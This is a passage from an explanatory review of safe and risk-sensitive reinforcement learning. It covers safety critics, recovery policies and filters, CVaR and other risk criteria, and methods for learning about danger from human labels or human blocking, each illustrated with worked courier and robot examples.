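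Recovery RL returns to using a second policy, a learned *recovery policy* that ignores the task and picks actions that minimise the critic's risk estimate. It takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and hands back control once the task policy's proposals are acceptable again.

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), introduced in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), redraws actions as SQRL does, but at most 100 times. If none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The critic is trained to overestimate danger. Training raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the record, so unfamiliar actions look worse. This makes the critic cautious on average, but as *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability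 on Ego-vision* (2021) points out, not necessarily at every state.

CSC also adjusts its threshold to the agent's recent record:

$$\text{threshold} = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{recent failure rate})$$

where χ is the highest failure rate per episode that the designer will accept. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed more often than the limit allows, the threshold is negative, no probability can pass it, and the agent simply takes the safest action it has drawn.

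| Method | What the agent does when the critic objects |
|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | A backup policy steers back to a safe state |
| SQRL | The task policy redraws until an action passes |
| Recovery RL | A recovery policy acts to minimise estimated risk |
| CSC | The task policy redraws up to 100 times, and the agent takes the draw with the lowest estimated risk |

Redrawing needs no second policy, but it can only choose among actions that the task policy samples. If the courier's policy steps east 99% of the time, all 100 draws will be east about 37% of the time, and the courier will then walk into the van even though the critic rated every draw too risky. A recovery policy doesn't have this weakness, but it has to learn how to escape, which may itself require some failures.

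SQRL and CSC also use the critic's risk estimate to train the task policy, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The task policy therefore learns to propose fewer dangerous actions, but it again trades reward against danger. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns from reward alone.

### Two experiments with learned critics

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods, and with an agent that ignored safety, on six simulated tasks. In Object Extraction, one of the tasks, a robot arm has to grasp a red block and lift it away from other blocks without toppling any of them, which would end the episode.

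Before learning began, they recorded 20,000 moves, guiding the gripper towards the block but adding random noise, so the gripper often knocked something over. Every method with a critic received the same recordings and trained its critic in the same way. The comparison therefore tests how an agent uses a risk estimate, rather than how good the estimate is.

Over ten runs, the version of Recovery RL whose recovery policy planned with a learned model of the environment completed the task more often and toppled blocks less often, on average, than any other method. A version whose recovery policy had no model did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic.

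Recovery RL's main measure is the number of successes divided by the number of failures, after adding one to each. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method, and it scored 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. But the ratio is a poor guide to absolute safety. A robot with 900 successes and 9 failures scores about 90, almost the same as the 91 for a robot with 90 successes and no failures.

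In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when failures happened. The critic had correctly estimated a high risk, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a system could call a human supervisor instead.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave CSC a harder starting point, with no recorded failures. They tested it in five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing an upright block across a table without tipping it over and a four-legged robot walking without falling. The limit on failures was 3% of episodes. They compared CSC with methods that included an unconstrained agent, an agent with a penalty of 10 for failing, CPO, and a method whose critic was an ensemble of networks.

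CSC reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and it earned at least as much reward as every other agent, including the unconstrained one. CPO and the ensemble method also ended up with almost no failures, but CSC reached that point much earlier. The 50% reduction is the best case, and each result comes from only four runs.

Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic had little experience to learn from. Average failures fell below the chosen limits only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent must fail a few times if its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed.

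They also prove a bound on each new policy's probability of failure. It has the same form as CPO's bound, minus a term that grows with the critic's overestimation. Enough overestimation can therefore cancel the possible overshoot, but the required amount may be impossible to reach. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the values used above for CPO, the critic would have to overestimate the cost advantage by more than 2.5 on average in the worst case. An advantage is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and an estimate of it can be off by at most 2. The proof also doesn't account for the neural network's errors early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues blame for the failures at a limit of zero.

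### Capping how often the agent may try an action

A filter with a threshold either allows an action or forbids it. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent explore an action less often the more dangerous it is. Their method is meant for tasks with many dead ends, which are states from which failure is certain whatever the agent does, though it may come much later. If the reward is also far away, random exploration almost always reaches a dead end before it finds anything useful. They call this the *bridge effect*.

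Their agent learns a second set of Q-values for a second problem, in which an undesired ending gives −1 and everything else gives 0, with no discounting. The best possible value in this problem, $Q_e(s,a)$, is minus the probability that the agent fails after taking action a, assuming it does its best to avoid failure from then on. Every action in a dead end has a value of −1, however long the failure takes to arrive. The probability η(s, a) with which the agent may choose an action is then subject to a cap:

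$$\eta(s,a) \le 1 + Q_e(s,a)$$

Suppose an action leads to a dead end with probability at least 1 − λ, where λ is any number between 0 and 1. Its value is at most −(1 − λ), so the cap lets the agent choose it with probability at most λ. For example, the agent can choose an action that leads to a dead end 95% of the time at most 5% of the time in that state. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy with this property *secure*.

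A simple way to respect the caps is to choose each action with probability proportional to its cap. Suppose the courier's values for moving north, east, south and west are 0, −1, −0.2 and −0.6. The caps are 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 2.2. The courier goes north 45% of the time, south 36% and west 18%, and never goes east into the traffic. Under ε-greedy exploration, it would have gone east on a quarter of its random moves.

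The cap is meant to allow some danger, because an action that often fails may also be the only way across the bridge. Sometimes no policy can satisfy every cap. If all four moves were 90% likely to end in failure, the caps would add up to only 0.4, but a policy's action probabilities must add up to 1. If the values start at zero, like Torrey's risk estimates, every cap also stays at 1 until the agent has found its first undesired endings.

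Fatemi and colleagues tested this secure random walk in two sets of experiments, one of them on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Like Torrey, they mainly wanted agents to learn faster where rewards are rare. Avoiding dead ends helps because an agent that has fallen off the bridge can no longer reach the far side.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues avoids those first failures by starting with a cautious policy that already stays within the safety budget. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to the cost it predicts if it takes the proposed action once and then follows the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

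Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and discounting is negligible. The agent takes the proposed action if that action and the cautious policy together are predicted to use 3 more, but not if they are predicted to use 5 more. To avoid underestimating risk, the prediction includes a penalty wherever the agent's learned model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy intervenes less.

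The task policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the task policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch wherever it can safely earn more reward itself.

The proof that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget requires strong assumptions. The cautious policy must be safe in every version of the environment consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. The environment must change smoothly, at a rate with known limits, and its noise must be Gaussian. The agent must also estimate its own uncertainty correctly.

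Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that takes 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tires. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Across five runs, the car satisfied the constraint throughout training and finished with about twice the cautious policy's reward. The method also stayed within its limits in all five tasks where the dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained under. But the car returned to a starting position between episodes, and learning without such resets remains an open problem.

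### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

Many shields check one move at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Each moment of acceleration may be safe, but the car may be going too fast to stop when the light turns red. The paper's shield judges whole *options*, behaviors that last several moves, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left".

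A short logic program computes the probability that each move is safe, from rules such as "a move into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe". The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities until the option ends. For example, an option of twenty moves that are each 99% safe is only about 82% safe. The agent learns this expected product from experience, much as it would learn a Q-function, so the designer doesn't need to supply a model of the environment.

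The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It doesn't forbid unsafe options, so if the policy strongly prefers a dangerous one, the agent may still choose it often. Suppose the policy assigns a 90% probability to an option rated 5% safe and a 10% probability to one rated perfectly safe. After reweighting, the agent still chooses the dangerous option 31% of the time.

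Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move instead of making the one it had chosen. Compared with a shield that checks one move at a time, the option shield reduced safety violations by 75% when it learned alongside the policy and by 98% when its critic had trained beforehand. All the agents learned to reach the goal.

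On the larger map, agents with an option shield that learned alongside the policy had 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that also used options, and those with a pretrained option shield had almost none. Agents with a shield that checked single moves also had few violations, but they never solved the task. Unshielded agents that chose single moves failed too, so the shield may not have caused the failure. Options reduce a long route to a few decisions, which helps any learner.

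These results assume that the logical rules and sensor readings are correct and that someone has already defined suitable options. The estimate also covers only the current option, so an option that brings the courier safely to the entrance to an alley gets a perfect score even if a van is sure to trap it there next.

### Learning the smallest safe correction

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) filters the movements of robots with many joints, where a small correction is often enough. Its critic uses a harm function h, supplied by the designer, instead of estimating a probability of failure. The function is negative when the robot is safe and positive when it isn't, and it rises with the severity of the violation. For a humanoid that must stay out of a person's space, h measures how far any part of its body intrudes.

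The critic estimates the lowest peak harm that the robot can still achieve after an action:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}$$

If the harm is −3 now and the best continuation peaks at −1, the action has value −1 and is safe. If the best continuation peaks at +2, a violation is unavoidable, but the robot can still prefer that action to one that leads to +5.

A second network, the filter, turns the proposed action a into a corrected action â. It learns to minimise

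$$\|\hat a - a\|^2 + w\,\max\{0,\ Q_h(s,\hat a) + m\}$$

where m is a safety margin and the weight w grows large during training. If the proposal is safe enough, the best correction is none at all. If it isn't, the filter makes a small change that brings it within the margin. If no safe action exists, the second term dominates and the filter heads for the least harmful action, so the robot doesn't need a separate emergency mode.

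In simulation, a humanoid with 29 joints had to walk at a given speed while keeping out of protected areas. In a second task, it was also pushed at the start of each episode. Falling over did not count as a violation. The simpler filter in the table treats the robot as a single moving point and corrects only its walking speed and direction. Each figure covers 4,096 trajectories.

| Controller | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Pushed: safe | Pushed: return |
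|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simpler filter, strict | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simpler filter, looser | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH matched the safety of the strict filter and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Its advantage over the looser filter was small, about 2 unsafe trajectories compared with 12, with almost the same return. After a push, it was slightly safer than either version of the simpler filter but earned a much lower return.

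These figures all describe finished controllers. FAITH learns from a large store of past moves that includes unsafe ones by design, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many violations it contains. They demonstrated the humanoid controller on a real robot, using boxes in place of a person, but didn't measure how often it was safe. They also acknowledge that the learned controller has no formal guarantee.

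### Whether separation removes the conflict

A major attraction of these designs is that the task policy doesn't have to weigh reward against danger. When a single objective covers both, an update that improves reward can undo progress on safety, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues argue that FAITH avoids this conflict because the task policy learns only from reward and the filter handles safety.

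*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent that maximises reward through a perfect filter does exactly as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, and replaces every other action with a safe one. It never changes the best safe policy's actions, so that policy earns its full return. No other policy can earn more through the filter, because the filter makes every policy safe.

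A learned filter changes what the task policy experiences. Suppose the courier's task policy proposes east, but the recovery policy goes north instead. If the move is recorded as north, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes east, and it may keep proposing it indefinitely. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome as if the courier had gone east. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabeling, the robot arm rarely completed Object Extraction.

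Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a Safety Gym task that rewards a simulated car for driving in a circle. When the task policy trained without taking the filter into account, its average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.44%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy that ignores the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which makes it harder for the filter to learn. Even when the two components have separate objectives, the training data for each depends on the other's behavior.

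The task policy also learns in an environment that keeps changing, because the same proposal may lead to a different action whenever the critic updates, even within one episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues have to assume that the critic and recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining to argue that the task policy improves steadily.

A filter that blocks an action also prevents the agent from collecting evidence that could show the action was safe, as at the courier's crossing. One remedy, used in FAITH, is to let a backup policy whose only objective is to minimise harm control the robot for part of some training runs. This gives the critic data on the outcomes of the backup policy's safest actions. Without it, the share of safe episodes in a simple braking task fell from 100% to about 84% on average, though the results varied widely between runs.

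Too much caution can slow or stop the task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits reduced failures but made the agents learn more slowly. Rahman and colleagues describe a *deadlock*, in which the safety policy moves the agent out of danger, the task policy takes it straight back, and this repeats forever. They point out that a deadlock may be acceptable if it keeps an expensive robot intact until someone comes to help.

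Their own system is cautious because of how it estimates risk. It first trains an adversary to cause as many violations as it can, then uses the adversary's critic to decide when to intervene. The critic therefore estimates the harm that would follow if the agent did its worst, rather than the harm the task policy is likely to cause. Like MaxPain's worst-case predictions, these estimates can make distant dangers look as serious as near ones.

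Even a perfect filter cannot remove the tradeoff between safety and return. The pushed humanoid's return was about a third lower with the filter than without it, because the humanoid sacrificed its balance to stay clear of the protected area. After a hard push, the steps that would keep it upright can lead into that area.

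## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

An agent restrained by a limit or a filter still tries to maximise its average return. Researchers in *risk-sensitive* reinforcement learning argue that this is the wrong objective, because good outcomes can offset disasters in an average. A courier that earns 10 on nine trips and −10 on the tenth has the same average as one that earns 8 every time. They instead have the agent maximise a quantity that gives bad outcomes more weight.

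### Two meanings of risk

For Torrey, and for Geibel and Wysotzki, risk concerns a particular bad event, such as a collision or an explosion. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, it usually concerns how much the return varies between episodes, or how low it falls in the worst ones. These two definitions can disagree about which option is riskier. Suppose the courier can choose between two routes that each have an average return of 6, and its reward function ignores damage to parked cars.

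| Route | Return | Chance of hitting a parked car | Variance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lane | 6 on every trip | 20% | 0 |
| Drawbridge | 10 on half the trips, 2 on the rest | 0% | 16 |

An agent takes the bridge if it minimises the chance of hitting something, but the lane if it minimises the variance of its return. A predictable return doesn't guarantee safety, as Geibel and Wysotzki's tank example showed, so García and Fernández consider variance-based criteria unsuitable for such problems. The two meanings of risk are more similar when the bad event itself lowers the return, as in the examples that follow.

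### Four criteria applied to three routes

Suppose the courier now has three routes. The short road earns 10 on 90% of trips and −10 for a collision on the other 10%. The ring road earns 7 on 99% of trips and −10 on 1%. The footpath always earns 4. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Criterion | Short road | Ring road | Footpath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **8** | 6.83 | 4 |
| Worst case | −10 | −10 | **4** |
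| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 5.06 | **6.56** | 4 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.5 | −5.40 | −0.83 | **4** |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.4 | **6.54** | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −10 | **5.3** | 4 |

The *worst-case criterion* ranks each policy by its lowest possible return, however unlikely. García and Fernández illustrate it with an example published by Heger in 1994. Leaving out a small term common to both, one policy averages 311 and the other 310, but the first can fall to 44 while the second always earns 310. Giving up one point on average there buys 266 in the worst case. Heger's version of Q-learning uses the update

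$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big\{\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big\}$$

so an estimate can fall but never rise. After one collision on the ring road, the courier would rate the move that led to it at −10 forever, no matter how many safe trips followed. The update assumes the worst about the environment but the best about the agent's own later moves, whereas MaxPain's worst-case predictions also assume that the agent plays badly.

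García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's alternative uses a weighted average of the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's algorithm did not.

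*Exponential utility*, which Howard and Matheson introduced to this kind of problem in 1972, offers a gradual transition between the average and the worst case. For a return R and a caution setting θ > 0, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

where the approximation holds for small θ. The exponential grows rapidly as the return falls, so bad outcomes dominate when θ is large. That is why the courier switches from the ring road to the footpath when θ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. According to García and Fernández, the best policy under this criterion may depend on the time step, and the criterion is hard to combine with methods such as Q-learning.

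*Mean minus variance* is simpler, but it also penalises unusually high returns. If customers on the footpath start tipping the courier 20 on one trip in ten, its average return rises from 4 to 6 and no trip is worse than before. But the variance rises from 0 to 36, so the score falls from 4 to 6 − 0.1 × 36 = 2.4. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare but severe events, and that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

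*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. In 100 trips on the ring road, the worst ten include on average one collision and nine trips worth 7, so the CVaR at 10% is (−10 + 63)/10 = 5.3. A related measure, *value at risk*, reports only the return at the edge of the worst 10%. That is 7 for the ring road, and it would still be 7 if a collision cost 1,000. For a fraction p, CVaR is also

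$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(R) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, y - R)\big] \Big\}$$

The best y is the value at risk. For the ring road, y is 7 and the average shortfall below it is 0.01 × 17 = 0.17, which gives 7 − 1.7 = 5.3 again. The designer still has to choose p. At 1%, the ring road's CVaR is −10, so the footpath ranks higher.

### Learning the whole distribution

An ordinary Q-function stores only the average return for each action, which is not enough to recover the variance or the tail of the distribution. *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead estimates the probability of each possible return. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) uses a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of returns. Suppose the courier receives a reward of −1 for moving into a state from which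 the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become −1 + 9 = 8 and −1 − 9 = −10, and their probabilities stay the same. If 8 is not on the grid, the algorithm divides its probability between the neighbouring grid values.

An ordinary Q-function would store only the average, 6.2. From the distribution, the agent can compute the CVaR or variance of any action's return, and a designer can change the criterion for choosing actions without changing what the estimate represents. Other versions fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns, such as the return that 5% of episodes fall below.

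However, choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step does not always maximise the CVaR of the whole episode. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the best action may depend on what has happened so far. For a fixed y, maximising CVaR means maximising the average of min(R, y), so returns above y count only as y. Suppose y is 7 and the courier can either end its trip now or run an errand that is equally likely to add 5 to its return or subtract 1. The errand lowers its average capped return from 7 to 6.5 if it has already earned 7, but raises it from 0 to 2 if it has earned nothing.

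The classical solution adds the running total to the state, but then the agent receives its only reward at the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) reformulate the problem so that the agent receives a reward at every step. They prove that their Q-learning algorithm converges and bound the error from discretizing the running total.

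### Estimating a tail with few examples

Having a place to store the tail does not supply the data to fill it. When an agent estimates the return at the edge of the worst few percent, the variance of its estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density there. If the density halves, the agent needs four times as much experience for the same precision. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) address this with a result from statistics that insurers and meteorologists also use. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

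$$P(\text{excess} \le x) = 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The excess is how far a return falls below the threshold, σ sets its typical size, and ξ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. With σ = 10 and ξ = 0.5, for example, the probability is 25% for an excess above 20 and about 6% for one above 60. The curve can give a probability for losses larger than any the agent has experienced.

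EVAC, an agent developed by Somavaji NS and colleagues, learns the better 96% of the return distribution in the usual way and uses a fitted curve for the worst 4%. When it updates an estimate, it draws the next state's return from the ordinary part 96% of the time and from the curve otherwise. It then favours actions with a good CVaR. Somavaji NS and colleagues show that this reduces the variance of the tail estimate if the threshold is known and the curve fits. But the agent fits the curve to the tail of its own learned distribution, so the curve does not reflect kinds of loss that the agent has never experienced.

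EVAC was tested in Safety Gym with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. In one layout, a large hazard lay across the direct route, and each step inside it had a 5% chance of a penalty. In the other, several smaller hazards lay near the goal, and the chance was 3%. The three agents tested for comparison also learned return distributions but had no special model of the tail. "Failures" are the percentage of time the robot spent in a hazard, whether or not it received a penalty.

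| Agent | Large hazard: failures | Large hazard: reward | Small hazards: failures | Small hazards: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC-DDPG | 18.3% | 4.20 | 20.2% | 5.22 |
| RAAC-TD3 | 12.1% | 5.55 | 22.3% | 4.87 |
| D-SAC | 10.9% | 5.21 | 12.9% | 5.51 |
| EVAC | 0.0% | 5.71 | 2.6% | 5.61 |

EVAC avoided the hazards without losing reward, although its episodes were 15 to 28% longer around the large hazard. It again had the fewest failures with three simulated running robots, but with one of those robots it earned only 173 points, compared with 588 for D-SAC.

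These results are averages over five trained agents per algorithm and do not show how often the robots entered hazards while learning. The penalties were also more common than they may seem, since a robot that spends 20 steps in the large hazard has a 64% chance of at least one. It would therefore soon have examples to learn from. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) applies the same theory to financial hedging in markets with rare extreme movements. Policies trained using this theory behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones.

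### Tail criteria on stored data with sparse rewards

Kang and Kwon compared several criteria for choosing actions in *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not act while it learns. Their results therefore do not address how to explore safely. Simulated robots had to cross mazes in which success was rare and far away. The policy generated several candidate actions, and a scoring rule picked one. Kang and Kwon changed only this rule.

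Their own rule gives less weight to returns that the agent is less likely to exceed. At their usual setting, it approximates the average return from the worst of three independent attempts. For the courier, that average would be 4.58 on the short road, 6.50 on the ring road and 4 on the footpath. The table shows how often the robots reached the goal, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Average | CVaR | Entropic risk | Mean minus variance | Kang and Kwon's rule |
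|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a large maze | 77% | 83% | 79% | 80% | 87% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with teleporters | 38% | 54% | 44% | 46% | 71% |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, exploratory data | 84% | 2% | 86% | 85% | 93% |

CVaR beat the average in the first two tasks but almost never succeeded in the third, even though Kang and Kwon had chosen the best fraction for each task. They attribute CVaR's weakness to its focus on the lower tail. If most recorded attempts from a state never reached the goal, that tail is probably the same for every action, so the agent has no reason to prefer one.

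Kang and Kwon conclude that reducing variance leads directly to higher success. Their rule had the lowest variance and the highest success in all three tasks, but the CVaR results don't follow this pattern. Compared with the average, CVaR raised variance by 8% in the second task and success improved. In the third, it reduced variance by 13% and success collapsed. Low variance doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that always fails has a perfectly predictable return. The comparison also doesn't measure harm, since success here means reaching a goal.

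### Blindness to success

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) describes a standard method in which an agent learning online runs a batch of episodes and adjusts its policy using only the worst fraction of them. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues object that this discards the good episodes, which may contain the strategy the agent needs, a problem they call *blindness to success*.

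In the Guarded Maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a guard who is present in 20% of episodes and demands 32 points on average. A longer path avoids the guard, so it has the best CVaR at 5%. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these episodes were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned from them.

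In most batches, moreover, every one of the worst episodes scored −32, because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the goal. The method weights each episode by how far its return lies below the edge of the worst 5%. When all the worst returns are equal, that distance is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Suppose a share b of the policy's episodes tie for the worst return, and b is larger than the fraction p that the method uses. The probability of escaping this trap within n updates, with N episodes each, is at most

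$$n\,e^{-2N(b-p)^2}$$

With b = 0.25, p = 0.05 and N = 400, it is less than one in ten million over a million updates. A larger batch lowers this bound.

Greenberg and colleagues start by optimising the average return over all episodes and gradually narrow to the worst 5% over the first 80% of updates. They also use a sampler that learns which conditions lead to poor returns and makes them more common, for example by posting the guard more often. The agent learned the long path only when they combined the two methods. With the gradual narrowing alone it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone it still failed to learn from its successful episodes. In a driving simulation where the car ahead occasionally braked hard, the combination reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% and avoided the rare accidents of an agent that maximised its average return.

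This answers the objection for an agent in a simulator, but it is less suitable for one that must be safe while it learns. The agent is least cautious when it knows least, the opposite of Torrey's schedule, and the sampler deliberately exposes it to more danger. The method also requires control over the environment. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) instead have the agent explore by shifting probability from the lower to the upper tail of its estimated returns. They aim to learn a cautious policy quickly, but optimism may lead the agent into danger during training.

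With a tail fraction of 10%, the standard method learns from only the worst two episodes in a batch of 20. Other methods also learn from the good episodes, without changing the environment. *Return capping*, a method from 2025, trains on every episode but caps returns at the value at risk. Luo and Delage add a second term to the standard method, the average of the returns at different points within the tail. It equals CVaR, so the goal stays the same, but the agent can learn this term step by step from every episode.

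Luo and Delage compared these methods over ten runs. In a maze where the short path crossed a cell with a highly variable reward, the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not always settle on the safer path, even though it received the value at risk in advance. Luo and Delage's method quickly learned the safer path. In a simulated moon landing, only their method learned to land almost always on the side without random rewards.

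In a third task, balancing a pole, the standard method learned slowly but avoided the region with random rewards, so its blindness does not always keep it from finding the cautious policy. Luo and Delage added the randomness to make that policy easy to recognise. Their tasks do not test whether an agent avoids accidents while learning, and it remains open whether the new part of their algorithm always converges.

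*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) proposes training walking robots to maximise average return while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep CVaR above a minimum. Good episodes still shape the policy because they count towards the average, and the constraint applies to the lower tail of returns rather than to an expected cost.

### Harm that nobody named

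Unlike an agent with anti-objectives, a risk-sensitive agent doesn't need a description of the harmful event. Suppose an open lane exposes the courier's parcels to rain, and customers refuse the wet ones. If the designer left rain out of the list of events, Torrey's agent could not form an anti-objective for it. A courier that maximises CVaR would still receive low returns on some trips through the lane, and it could learn to go another way.

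But the CVaR courier would not learn why the open lane is risky. If its state doesn't include the weather, it will avoid the lane on dry days too, and it may have to ruin more parcels in the next open lane before it learns to avoid that one. Torrey's agent, by contrast, can apply what it learns from one van to every other van of the same type. The CVaR courier would also keep hitting parked cars in the narrow lane, because that damage never lowers its return.

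## Learning about danger without causing it

Most of the agents described so far learn what is dangerous from their own failures, as Torrey's agent does with the skull. Some researchers argue that an agent should never learn about disasters by causing them. It then has to learn about them from another source, such as human judgment, the behavior of experts or a simulator. Any of these sources can leave out a danger, and the consequences depend on which one does.

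### Asking people about imagined behavior

Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that the usual ways of training agents from human feedback require an agent to visit an unsafe state before anyone can tell it that the state is unsafe, because people rate what the agent has already done. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present ReQueST, a method that instead asks people to rate behavior that never happened.

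ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded experience, such as random wandering. It then uses the model to make up short sequences of behavior, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels. Finally, the agent plans its actions using the environment model and the predicted rewards. The predicted reward for a step is

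$$\hat R = \sum_{c} p(c)\,R_c$$

where p(c) is the networks' average probability for label c and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that label. In one test, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that the networks rate 30% good, 60% neutral and 10% unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

Sequences chosen at random would waste much of the person's time, so ReQueST looks for four types:

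- sequences on which the networks disagree, because a label there is likely to change their predictions
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which reveal bad behavior that the networks mistake for good
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- sequences that differ most from those already labeled

Another setting controls how realistic the sequences must be. In a car-racing game, the sequences with the lowest predicted reward showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible. Removing these sequences hurt performance more than removing any other type, because unsafe states are rare unless the system looks for them.

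The main safety test was a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from the trap. In the final test, it started in the upper right corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods requested labels only for real behavior from the training start. They did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap about 75% of the time.

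This test was easier than it sounds because Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement by hand, and each imagined sequence was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. A program that knew the right answers also replaced the human. The test therefore shows that labels for unvisited places can protect an agent, but not that an agent can learn to imagine those places. In the racing game, ReQueST learned its model from images, but Reddy and colleagues say that such models can be hard to learn in complex visual environments.

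ReQueST cannot collect labels for a danger that its model never generates. If the courier's records contain no fog, the imagined trips will probably contain none, and nobody will be able to label fog as dangerous. Collecting the records can also cause accidents, because random wandering may lead into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one set of records can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the wandering. The person labelling the sequences also has to recognise harm in them, which may be impossible in a task like managing a public transit system.

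### Blocking actions before they happen

People can also judge real actions, if they can step in quickly enough. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent play Atari games and checked every action before it reached the game. If an action would have been catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty, so it could learn from the mistake without causing the catastrophe.

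Nobody can watch and block unsafe actions for the tens of millions of frames that such agents need, so Saunders and colleagues recorded the human's decisions and trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate them. They set it to err on the side of blocking. After 4.5 hours, the human stopped watching and the Blocker took over permanently.

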